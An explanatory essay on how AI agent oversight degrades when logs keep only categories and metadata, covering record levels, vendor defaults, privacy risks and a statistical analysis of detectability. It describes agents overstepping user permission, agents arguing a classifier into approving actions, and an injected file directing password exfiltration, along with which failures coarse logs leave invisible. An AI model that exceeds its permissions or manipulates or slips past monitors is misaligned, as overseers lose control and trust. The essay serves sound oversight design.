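# What oversight of AI agents loses when monitors see categories instead of content

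## What the record of an AI agent's work can contain

Overseers of AI agents use records to check what the agents do, during the work or afterwards, so that a person can step in when something goes wrong. A complete record contains every instruction the agent received, every file it opened and every line it wrote. Such a record is long, costly to store and full of other people's private information, so many organisations keep only the name of each tool the agent used, the time, a size and perhaps a label such as "file edit". An overseer working from this reduced record will catch some failures and miss others, depending on what was left out.

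An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file editor, a command line, a browser or a database, and permission to use them over many steps. The model gets a task and emits a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs it needs, called arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this process until it declares the task done. It usually also writes out some reasoning along the way. Here, "content" means all the text, code and data that an agent reads and produces, including its reasoning.

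SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project with a public pool of more than 665,000 steps by coding agents, defines a session as one continuous trace of work. A session often spans several requests, each running from one user input to the agent's final response. A monitor is the software or person that examines the record of a session and raises flags. The overseer is the person or organisation that receives the monitor's output and decides what to do about it.

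### Six levels of detail

Suppose a bug in an online shop's software drops the apartment number whenever a customer's address contains a comma. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug and repair the damaged customer records. The agent makes five tool calls. It reads the file that handles addresses, edits one line, runs the tests, searches the customer database for damaged addresses (finding 212), and writes the corrected addresses back. Then it reports to the developer.

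| Level of record | What it would store about this session |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The developer's request word for word; the agent's reasoning ("the code splits at every comma and keeps two parts, but the original order forms still have the full address"); all five calls with their arguments and results, including the old and new code and the 212 addresses; the closing report |
| Action record | The five calls with their arguments and results, and the closing report, without the reasoning |
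| Summary | "The agent fixed an address-handling bug and corrected 212 customer records." |
| Event metadata | Five lines like this one: 10:04:30, `update_database`, 0.8 seconds, 14 KB sent to the customer database, no error |
| Category label | "Software maintenance" for the session, or one label per call: file read, file edit, command, database read, database write |
| Aggregate | One more session in the day's total of 340, and five more tool calls in the day's total of 2,900 |

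Moving down the table means coarsening the record, or replacing it with a less detailed one in which things that differed now look the same. For example, a repair to the address code and a repair to the tax calculation look different in the transcript, but both have the category label "file edit".

The order is a little rough in the middle, because the summary and the event metadata each contain information that nobody could work out from the other. The summary includes the purpose of the work and the number of customers it affected but no times, while the metadata has times to the fraction of a second but no purpose. Labels are hard to rank for a different reason, which is that how useful they are depends on where they came from. Anyone can derive "database write" from the tool's name, but a person or a model has to look at the content, or guess, to arrive at "software maintenance".

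For the metadata level there is a public vocabulary. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data, and its word for the record of one operation is a "span". With the field names from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for the database update would look roughly like this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name        execute_tool
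gen_ai.tool.name             update_database
gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_5
(start and end time)         10:04:30.1 to 10:04:30.9
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   [opt-in] the update command, with the addresses
gen_ai.tool.call.result      [opt-in] 212 rows updated
```

Without the two opt-in fields, the record lacks the number of rows, since that number is in the result. It also lacks a destination. The conventions list the address of the server that runs the model, but they list it for calls to the model, not for tool calls. So the standard fields for a tool call contain less than the metadata row in the table, which has a size and a destination.

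Monitoring products also differ in which parts of the record they send. Grafana's *Set up and monitor coding agents* describes three settings for sending coding-agent sessions to the company's monitoring service. One of them, `no_tool_content`, sends the conversation but withholds the tools' arguments and results. This is close to the reverse of an action record, because the overseer at the shop could read what the agent said about the repair but not see the repair itself. Two products can also use the same name for settings that send different data. Grafana's `metadata_only` setting sends tool names and keeps all arguments on the developer's machine. OpenLIT, another monitoring tool, has a setting of the same name that also includes file paths, according to its *Privacy & Governance* documentation. With Grafana's version, an overseer would learn that the agent opened a file, but not that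 it was the address file.

The top row of the table is also somewhat idealized. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists several gaps that remain after an administrator turns on the recording of tool content. By default, the software cuts each item off at 60 KB and notes the original length. Calls that end in an error produce no output event, and neither do file reads that return an image or a PDF. If the search for damaged addresses had returned a very large table, the "full" record would hold only the beginning of it.

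### Linkage

Records also vary in linkage, which is how well a monitor can tell which ones belong to the same task, agent, account or customer. Linkage has little to do with how detailed each record is.

If the shop kept the full content of all five calls but filed each one separately, with no shared identifier, a reader could see the exact line that changed in the edit and the 212 addresses in the database update. But the reader couldn't reliably tell that one followed from the other, or that a single agent did both. Suppose the shop instead kept only the tool name and time of each call, and labeled all five with the same session number, developer's name and code repository. The reader could then follow the order of the work, count the developer's other sessions that week, and notice that this was the first one to touch the customer database, but couldn't see what the agent wrote there.

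Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on two kinds of records. The first is traffic from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. The researchers analyzed this traffic one tool call at a time because they did not want to guess how each customer had built its agent. This let them study a broad range of agents, but they could not reconstruct how single actions add up to longer sequences. The second is from Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where they could link requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from start to finish.

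The linking field in the OpenTelemetry conventions is `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which software must fill in only when it has such an identifier available. Model calls carry this field, while a tool call's position in a tree of spans shows where it belongs in the run. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows one span for the agent's whole run, with a branch for each model call and each tool call. Claude Code can export a similar tree, in which the work of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) appears under the call that started it. This export is off until an administrator enables it.

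Each kind of link needs its own identifier. A conversation ID links the five calls to each other, but it does not link this session to the developer's next one, and a user name does not link two accounts with the same owner. Grafana offers tags for user, repository and branch, which an organisation has to switch on. Grafana says the tags are for attributing cost, but they are just as useful to an overseer. Repository and branch can be lost before the sessions are, because Grafana looks them up in a separate store from the session summaries. Once that store passes its retention period, the sessions stay on the chart but the breakdown lists them under "unknown".

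### What the monitor reads and what the overseer sees

Suppose the overseer at the shop receives only the line "database write, no concerns" about the session. A program that saw only the tool's name could have produced it. So could a classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, after reading the entire transcript with all 212 addresses. The line looks the same either way, though the classifier's verdict would rest on far more evidence.

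Celigo, which sells software for connecting business applications, has the second kind of arrangement. Its guardrails automatically check content as an agent runs. By default, the log of a check contains the name of the policy, a pass or a fail, any violation with its severity, and the action that followed. Only the detailed log includes the request the guardrail examined, its raw response and the reasoning behind the evaluation, and that log can't be selected until an owner or administrator consents to storing this material. The guardrail examines the text under either setting, but the setting determines how much of the text a person can read later.

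A different company can run the monitor. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes an optional feature in which a language model scores an agent's output. Grafana sends the messages, prompts and tool calls to whichever provider runs the scoring model.

When content is removed affects what a monitor can do with it. *Data Privacy & Redaction*, from another monitoring vendor, Dash0, describes two options. A plugin can strip content on the developer's machine, so that no monitor at Dash0 ever receives it. Alternatively, Dash0 can receive the content, run automatic evaluations on it as it arrives, and replace the sensitive values with "REDACTED" before storing anything. Dash0 points out that stripping at the source protects the customer's privacy better. Redaction on arrival gives the overseer a better-informed verdict, but nobody can check it against the original afterwards.

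OpenAI's internal set-up records more. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) notes that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened (a process started, a file changed, a network connection was attempted), so the security team has to work out why. OpenAI therefore also logs users' prompts, approval decisions and tool results for its coding agent, Codex. When a security alert fires, a second AI agent examines those logs, including the original request, and passes its analysis to human reviewers. These reviewers start from a summary, as the shop's overseer does with the one-line verdict, but their summary is based on a log that includes the content of the agent's work.

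A middle option is to keep the content in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems where the data is sensitive or the volume is high. An overseer without access to that storage sees no more than if the content had not been kept, but someone can still grant them access.

### What common tools record by default

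After an incident, an organisation often has only the records its tools kept by default. In late 2026, those defaults differ between tools.

Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, monitoring software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. The stated reasons are cost, regulation and access control. In the project's walkthrough, which uses the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, the default record contains model names, durations and counts of tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. The conventions have since moved to their own repository. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, they still have the status "Development" there, and capturing content is still opt-in.

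Claude Code takes the same approach. According to the settings table in Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it does not log prompts, the model's responses or tool details by default. Tool details include the text of shell commands and the names of most tools that reach the agent through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to outside services. If the shop's database were connected through MCP, the default record would omit even the name `update_database`.

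By default, Grafana's coding-agent integrations send the model's name, token usage, tool names, timing and cost, and leave prompts, responses and tool content on the developer's machine. Its general software development kit, which developers build into their own agents, defaults to capturing system prompts and messages unaltered and storing tool calls and results. Grafana keeps conversation data for 30 days unless a customer arranges otherwise.

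The JavaScript kit for Sentry, a widely used service for tracking software errors, used to leave out AI inputs and outputs. Version 11 collects both unless the developer opts out, according to Sentry's *From one switch to a control panel*, and the company warns customers to study the new defaults before they upgrade. Sentry's *Data Collected for React*, last updated on 3 December 2026, confirms the new behaviour. Kits for other programming languages will change on their own timetables. When Sentry's standard scrubbing is on, it replaces email addresses, credit card numbers, IBANs, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a kind of login credential) in AI content, according to Sentry's *Data Privacy*. Postal addresses are not on that list, so the record would still contain those of the shop's 212 customers, including street and apartment number.

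OpenLIT also defaults to full capture. Another product can change an agent's defaults during set-up. LangWatch, a monitoring service, has a set-up command for Claude Code that turns on the four content settings Anthropic leaves off, on the grounds that content makes a trace worth reading. The same session with the same version of Claude Code would therefore leave the developer's request in LangWatch's records, but only names, counts, costs and times in Grafana's.

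## The case for coarse records, premise by premise

Organisations that keep only categories and metadata about their agents have an argument for doing so, though they rarely write it out in full. It has five premises:

1. Stored content endangers the people whose information is in it.
2. Reading every transcript costs too much.
3. More content can mislead a monitor, so a monitor with less to read may do better.
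4. Categories and metadata are not themselves sensitive.
5. Categories and metadata are enough for oversight.

The case for coarse records can fail even if content is as dangerous, expensive and misleading as its critics think, because oversight might have to be costly and intrusive, as bank audits are. The case therefore depends mostly on the claim that categories are enough, which has the least support.

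### Stored content endangers the people in it

In the shop example, the 212 customers with damaged addresses never dealt with the agent and probably don't know it exists, but a full transcript contains all of their home addresses.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers records like this. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. It also forbids organisations to keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Neither rule bans transcripts, but if the shop wants to keep the 212 addresses to check its agent for harmful mistakes, it has to show that "212 rows updated" would not be enough. The legal question therefore depends partly on the last premise, because a detailed record is harder to justify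 the better a coarse one works for oversight.

Banks, hospitals and law firms also have duties of confidentiality. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that such firms could not adopt Anthropic's most capable models while the company required their data to be stored for 30 days. Willing calls that storage a violation of the GDPR, which is too strong, since the regulation sets no limit in days. Some regulated firms also have duties to keep content. US securities rules require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, so a broker whose agent writes to clients needs more than a log of labels.

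There is already evidence that stored content is at risk. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, with bait hidden in each one. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that the bait had exposed breaches at three providers, theft of prompts, and disregard for zero data retention, which is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request.

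The bait consisted of unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each appeared in a single prompt and had no legitimate use. If anyone tried one, Dragos knew that someone had read the prompt containing it. Dragos could then look up the model, route and privacy setting used for that prompt.

In the largest of the three breaches described in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers copied everything Dragos sent to the provider during several brief periods in late October. They got a couple of hundred AWS keys this way and tested some within hours. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them.

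In one breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Dragos takes this to mean that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a rule against storage could not have helped, because the theft happened before there was anything to store. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had zero data retention switched on.

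An AI lab in China, which Dragos does not name, opened the links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. Twenty-four days after one of those prompts was sent, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies explains that whoever posted the whole link must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

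OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many model providers, acted on the research in November. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model), some of them as a precaution. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, summarises a notice from one provider, the AI company MiniMax, that should worry anyone who runs a monitor. MiniMax's security monitoring had itself copied links from forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, into security logs and automatically opened some. MiniMax has since deleted the links from its logs and found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

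Bait catches only thieves who use what they steal, so three breached providers is a minimum. The count can't be turned into a rate for ordinary customers, because nobody has published how much traffic those providers handled. Dragos did not observe the theft of real customers' data, but reasonably inferred it because the same providers were processing real requests alongside the bait.

The premise is true, but it applies to more than storage. Content is at risk in every copy and at every company it passes through, and Dragos found that several hundred of the roughly two thousand routes it traced included a system it could not identify. An overseer who deletes transcripts removes only one copy. Sending the agent's requests straight to the company that runs the model might protect the 212 customers more than deleting transcripts does, and the overseer would lose no evidence.

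### Reading every transcript costs too much

The premise that there are too many transcripts to read is plainly true for human readers. The shop's agents run 340 sessions a day. If an average transcript is 40,000 tokens long, or about 30,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need two hours to read it. Reading a day's transcripts would take 680 hours, so the shop would have to employ 85 people to read for eight hours a day.

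The calculation is different for a language model, where the cost is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the figures below assume $3 per million tokens read. At 30 cents, each figure would be a tenth as large.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Event metadata only, at 50 tokens per tool call | 145,000 | $0.44 |
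| Each transcript once, after the session | 13.6 million | $41 |
| The transcript so far, before every tool call | 58 million | $174 |

The last row assumes that transcripts grow evenly, so the monitor reads an average of 20,000 tokens per call. The table leaves out the tokens the monitor writes and caching discounts, which many providers give for text their model has recently processed.

Reading everything once costs about $15,000 a year, which is almost a hundred times the cost of reading the metadata but far less than one salary. A fairer comparison might be with the cost of the agent itself, which rereads its growing transcript before each step. If a session has *n* tool calls and ends with a transcript of *T* tokens, the agent reads roughly *nT*/2 tokens, while a monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads *T*. At equal prices, the monitor's reading costs 2/*n* as much as the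 agent's, which is a bit under a quarter for the shop's short sessions and 2% for a session with a hundred calls. Caching raises this fraction by making the agent's rereading cheaper, and using a cheaper monitor model lowers it.

A provider with a million such sessions a day would pay $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year, to have each one read once. That is a large sum, but the provider would also be collecting revenue from those sessions.

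Anthropic already pays for something similar on part of its traffic. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, and the company no longer charges users on those plans for the small number of extra tokens. This shows that routine checking can be cheap enough to provide at no charge, but not that complete reading can be, because the classifier gets a trimmed record and doesn't run on many ordinary actions. Cheap first-stage checks can lower the cost further.

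False alarms are the harder burden to reduce. On Anthropic's internal traffic, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If a monitor at the shop flagged harmless calls at the same rate, it would raise about 12 false alarms a day, which would take two hours to review at ten minutes each. At a million sessions a day, it would raise 34,000, enough full-time work for some 700 people. Claude Code avoids most of this work by sending a blocked action back to the agent, which then looks for a safer way. It calls in a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. An overseer who wants to know whether the agent did something wrong can't leave that question to the agent. A coarse record doesn't save the reviewer time either, because whoever follows up a flag still needs to read the content.

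At about four bytes per token, the shop's transcripts take up roughly 54 megabytes a day, so storage hardly matters at this scale. Cost is a poor reason to throw the content away, though it is a sound reason not to have people read everything, and for a very large provider it may be a reason not to have a strong model read everything.

### More content can mislead a monitor

This premise rests on real monitors being language models, which text can sway. It sounds odd because a monitor could in principle ignore whatever it doesn't need.

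The best-documented case is Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic saw that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve them instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, with their arguments. The software removes all other text the agent wrote and everything the tools returned. Apart from the user's messages, the classifier therefore sees less than an action record contains.

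Anthropic strips the agent's prose so that the classifier judges the agent's action and not its justification. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the classifier to allow an action it should block, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, or that the thing it was about to delete was certainly its own.

Tool results are withheld from the classifier for a different reason. A web page or file can contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection), and a classifier that reads it is exposed to the same instructions as the agent. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send the project's stored passwords to an outside address "for validation". The classifier never reads that file, but it does read the agent's command to send the passwords, which conflicts with what the user asked for regardless of what prompted it.

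Anthropic also tested the classifier with longer and shorter records. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on a test set of "overeager" actions, in which an agent that is honestly trying to help goes beyond what its user allowed. Anthropic thinks leaving these out makes the record easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own behaviour. Showing the classifier only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for, because the record didn't include their requests. These comparisons are the most direct evidence for the premise, but Anthropic gives no figures for them.

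It does give figures for the version it released:

| Test set | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | missed 5.7% |

The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions (17%), and with a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

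Anthropic acknowledges that the trimming limits what the classifier can check. If an agent cancels "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. At the shop, the classifier could check that the agent was writing 212 addresses to the database, which is roughly what the developer wanted, but not that those addresses matched the original order forms.

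So the premise is true, at least for this classifier and this kind of misbehaviour, but it doesn't really support coarse records. Anthropic removed the material most likely to mislead and kept the most informative material in full. Auto mode's classifier reads the complete text of every command it checks, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. With only the label "command", it couldn't distinguish a test run from the deletion of a shared branch.

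It also withheld that material only from the classifier. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions before the agent receives them. File edits inside the project skip the classifier on the grounds that people can review them later through version control, which stores past versions of the code. That exemption depends on the content being kept. An organisation can store a full transcript and give each monitor the part it handles best. If it deleted the agent's reasoning from the record, it could no longer monitor that reasoning, a practice Anthropic describes as a complement to checking actions.

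### Categories and metadata are not themselves sensitive

Governments made much the same claim about telephone records. In the United States and elsewhere, the law long gave far less protection to the facts about a call (who called whom, when and for how long) than to the conversation. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), the Stanford researchers Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested whether this difference was justified.

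The researchers recruited volunteers who installed an app on their Android phones. The app sent them the phone's log of calls and texts, but not what was said or written. It also sent information from the volunteer's Facebook account for checking the results. The final dataset had 823 participants, more than 250,000 calls and more than 1.2 million texts.

The researchers first tried to match the phone numbers to names. An automated search of Facebook, Yelp and Google's business directory identified 32% of a random sample of 30,000 numbers. For a smaller sample, they added manual searches and a cheap commercial look-up service and identified 82%, so a phone number alone did little to hide whose it was.

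US intelligence analysts could start from one suspect's number, collect the records of everyone in contact with it, and then collect the records of everyone in contact with those people. Each step is called a "hop". The researchers also estimated that two hops from a single number would reach about 25,000 people. The government had previously allowed three hops, and cut the limit to collect fewer people's records, according to Stanford News (2016). Mutchler suggested that a shorter time window could reduce the number of people further.

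The researchers then looked for private facts. One participant called local neurology practices, a specialist pharmacy and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another called a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. Within three weeks, a third called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis equipment. MindBlog (2016), a science blog, lists conclusions one could draw about the participants, including illness, an interest in buying a rifle, a plan to grow marijuana and an abortion. The researchers confirmed two of these inferences, the heart condition and the rifle, from public information.

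The study's participants volunteered, so they are not a fair sample of phone users, and the researchers call their dataset small and unrepresentative in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reprints. The striking cases are individual stories. They prove that such inferences are possible for some people, but they don't show how often an analyst would guess right. Still, a few solid counterexamples are enough to refute a premise as broad as "metadata are not sensitive".

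The phone study's inferences depended mainly on two features of its data, and agent metadata can have both. The destination of each call was informative in itself, because a clinic's number belongs to a clinic. Months of calls were also linked to one phone, so calls to a pharmacy, a hotline and a neurologist together indicated a diagnosis. If a patient's personal assistant agent contacts the same neurology practice, pharmacy and support group over several weeks, a log of destinations and times reveals the patient's condition about as well as a phone bill would. For the business agents at the shop, the log reveals more about the developer (when she works, which repositories she touches, how often her agent fails) than about the customers.

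Without those features, the risk falls quickly. A stranger who reads "database write, 10:04:30" learns nothing about anyone's health. Counts over thousands of sessions reveal even less about individuals, unless a group is so small that the count describes one person. Some category labels, such as "file edit", are harmless, but "cyber misuse, high severity" attached to a named account is an accusation, and a false one could cause a customer to lose access.

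This is a problem for the whole argument, because the linkage and destinations that make metadata sensitive also make it useful to an overseer. If nobody can infer from a record that a customer is ill, then usually nobody can infer from it that a customer is planning a crime. The claims that coarse records reveal nothing private and that they reveal enough for oversight can both be true only when the misconduct looks very different from private life, as it does when an agent makes 50,000 database calls overnight.

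### Categories and metadata are enough for oversight

Nobody seems to have directly measured, across the whole range of possible failures, how much oversight of agents suffers when an organisation replaces transcripts with categories. Older evidence about people comes from online platforms and intelligence agencies, which faced the same choice.

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, surveyed online services about how they find abuse. The few respondents together served billions of users. Pfefferkorn divided their methods into those that require the service to be able to read users' content at will, such as automated scanning, and those that don't, such as metadata analysis and user reports. More services used reporting tools than used scanning or metadata analysis. They did not rate scanning as especially useful for most kinds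 of abuse, but they strongly agreed that it worked best for finding images of child sexual abuse.

This is decent evidence that a service can do a lot without reading everything, but it is weaker support for keeping only categories, because user reports include content. Someone in the conversation reads a threatening message and forwards it. User reports work because abuse on a platform usually has a victim who notices it. If an agent quietly introduces a flaw into software, its user may not notice for months, and if the user is the one misusing the agent, nobody in the session would want to report it. The survey also collected the services' opinions of their tools and did not measure how much abuse each tool caught.

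Meta's change to Messenger is closer to an experiment. In December 2023, Meta began to encrypt personal chats end to end by default, after which it could no longer scan them. US companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, the first full year after the change.

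Encryption does not explain the whole drop of 15.7 million reports, because 8.7 million of it comes from counting differently. In 2024 companies could bundle many reports about one widely shared item into a single report, and NCMEC estimates that the year's 20.5 million reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. That leaves a fall of about 7 million. NCMEC names Meta's encryption as a cause of the decline, but Meta phased it in over months, and a US law of May 2024 widened the range of offences that companies must report, which should have raised the numbers. The number of reports also doesn't equal the number of offenders or victims. Facebook said in 2021 that copies of just six videos had made up more than half of the child-exploitation content it reported over two months in late 2020. The totals therefore can't show whether the fall of 7 million reflects a great many missed crimes,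 or far fewer missed crimes and many missing duplicates.

The direction does fit what Pfefferkorn's respondents said. Scanning for abuse images works largely by comparing files with a database of known ones, which is impossible without the files. Agent monitoring has a few close parallels, such as detecting known malicious software or a company's own secret documents being sent outside the company. Other cases have no list of known bad items. A subtly wrong line in the shop's tax calculation has probably never existed before, so a monitor has to understand the line and what it was supposed to do. Losing the content would hurt monitoring at least as much in these cases, though for a different reason.

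The US phone-records programme tested metadata at its most powerful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' call records in bulk, including numbers, times and durations, and kept them for five years. Every call was tied to a number at both ends, which made linkage excellent. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reviewed the results in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

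A smaller successor program, in which phone companies held the records and the NSA requested them, did little better. The Board reported in 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two contained information the FBI didn't already have, and one of those led to an investigation.

Defenders of metadata can fairly reply that the Board measured what the programme added to investigators' other sources, including wiretaps, informants and ordinary warrants for phone records. An overseer of agents may have no other sources, in which case metadata could add a lot. The Board also accepted that the records were of some use once investigators had a suspect, since they could show who that person's contacts were, or that a foreign plot had no American branch. That use should carry over well to agents. After an incident at the shop, a linked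 log of tool names would show the overseer which other sessions had touched the customer database, though not what they did there.

The arithmetic of rare events carries over less well. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and a metadata monitor has a detection rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be very respectable. Out of a million sessions, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 50 of them along with 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 200 is correct, and somebody has to look at the content to find out which, because the monitor has already used the metadata to raise the flags. If the organisation has deleted the content, the overseer can only ignore the flags or penalise about 200 customers for every bad one it stops.

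Agents are easier to oversee than people in one respect. An organisation can decide in advance which tools and destinations its agent may use, whereas the NSA could not tell Americans whom they might call. A category alone can then show a violation. If the shop's address-fixing agent is not allowed to use the payments system, the single entry "payments database, read" is enough, and nobody needs to see a card number. Sizes can also reveal a problem when the harm is large. The 212 corrected addresses took up 14 KB, so a faulty script that overwrote 40,000 customer records would show up as a transfer of about 2.6 MB. Coarse records can also reveal runaway loops, soaring bills, a sudden burst of deletions, or an agent that is still working hours after it finished its task.

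In these cases the agent uses the wrong tool, or uses a tool too much. The premise holds for those harms, and an overseer would need very little private information. It fails when the agent uses a permitted tool the normal number of times but gives it the wrong input. If the agent had sent the 212 customers' parcels to 212 other people's homes, the event metadata would still read `update_database`, 0.8 seconds, 14 KB, no error.

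## When a failure is invisible in a record and when it is only hard to see

No monitor that reads only the event metadata can catch the misdirected parcels. Other failures leave a trace in a coarse record, but the trace may be too slight or ambiguous for the overseer to act on. Paying for a better monitor can help with the second kind of failure but not the first, so the two need separate names.

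A failure is **invisible** in a record if each possible entry appears at the same rate in sessions with the failure as in sessions without it. It is **faint** if the rates differ only slightly. It is **unprovable** if an entry gives the overseer reason to suspect the session was bad but not enough evidence to be sure.

The parcels are an invisible failure. A failure would be faint if careful sessions at the shop skipped the software tests 10% of the time and careless ones skipped them 12% of the time. A 2.6 MB write to the customer database, where 14 KB is normal, looks alarming but would be unprovable as a failure, because a developer may have asked the agent to reformat every postcode.

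Detecting an invisible failure requires a different kind of record, because the existing one looks the same whether or not the failure occurred. More records of the same kind can help reveal a faint failure, if linkage lets a monitor combine them over time. A failure that is unprovable from the record usually requires someone to open the content, though it can still be easy to notice, as the 2.6 MB write is.

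### Comparing two sets of records

A log is a function *f* that turns the transcript *t* of a session into the record *r* that the organisation keeps, so *r* = *f*(*t*). If two transcripts have the same record, any verdict that a monitor computes from the record must be the same for both. Mahran (2026) builds a theory of AI evaluation on this fact in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

A failure is invisible when every record is as common among bad sessions as among good ones. In symbols, *G*(*r*) = *B*(*r*) for every record *r*, where *G*(*r*) is the share of good sessions that have *r* and *B*(*r*) is the share of bad sessions that have it. One shared record isn't enough, because bad sessions nearly always produce some entries that good sessions produce too. Mahran proves the corresponding result for a monitor that reads a model's outputs, showing that every detector is useless exactly when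 the frequencies of the things the monitor can tell apart stay the same.

Whether a failure is invisible can depend on the workload. A bug might make the agent read from the database when it should write, and vice versa. If half of the shop's sessions call for a read and half for a write, the log shows an even split with or without the bug. Once 80% of sessions call for a read, the log shows 80% writes, and the bug is obvious. The misdirected parcels stay invisible under any workload, because each wrong update leaves the same record as the right one would have.

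When the frequencies do differ, the size of the difference limits what a monitor can achieve. A monitor that sees only *r* amounts to a choice of which records to flag. Its detection rate *D* is the sum of *B*(*r*) over the flagged records, and its false positive rate *F* is the sum of *G*(*r*) over the same records. To make the gap *D* − *F* as large as possible, it should flag every record that is more common among bad sessions than among good ones. Statisticians call the resulting gap the total variation distance between the two distributions:

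TV(*G*, *B*) = largest possible (*D* − *F*) = ½ Σ |*B*(*r*) − *G*(*r*)|

The symbol Σ means adding up over all possible records. *B* and *G* each add up to 100%, so if *B* is higher than *G* on some records, it must be lower by the same total on others. The sum counts this difference twice, so the formula halves it. A total variation (TV) of 0 means the failure is invisible, and a TV of 1 means good and bad sessions never produce the same record. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022) state in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* that the smallest possible sum of the miss rate (1 − *D*) and the false positive rate is 1 − TV.

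Here is the example of the skipped tests with one more label:

| Session label | Careful sessions | Careless sessions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests once | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| Ran the tests several times | 20% | 22% | +2 points |
| Ran no tests | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The total variation is half of 4 + 2 + 2, or 4 points. The best monitor flags the last two labels, and so flags 34% of the careless sessions and 30% of the careful ones.

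If the shop coarsens the log to "ran tests" and "ran no tests", the total variation drops to 2 points. The merged label combines a category that is rarer in careless sessions with one that is more common, so the differences partly cancel. Merging the last two of the original labels instead would leave the total variation unchanged, because both shift in the same direction in careless sessions. With a single label for all three, the total variation is zero and the carelessness is invisible in the log.

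Merging could not have raised the gap above 4 points. Any monitor that works on the coarse log can also work on the detailed log by first doing the merging itself, so the detailed log always allows a gap at least as large.

### Few bad sessions, many false alarms

The gap between the two rates is a poor guide to an overseer's workload when bad sessions are rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and two monitors each catch 90% of bad sessions, one by reading a detailed record and the other by reading a coarse one.

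| | Detailed record | Coarse record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 30% |
| Bad sessions flagged, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 10 | about 3,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 31% | 0.15% |
| Review time at ten minutes per flag | 2.4 hours | 500 hours |

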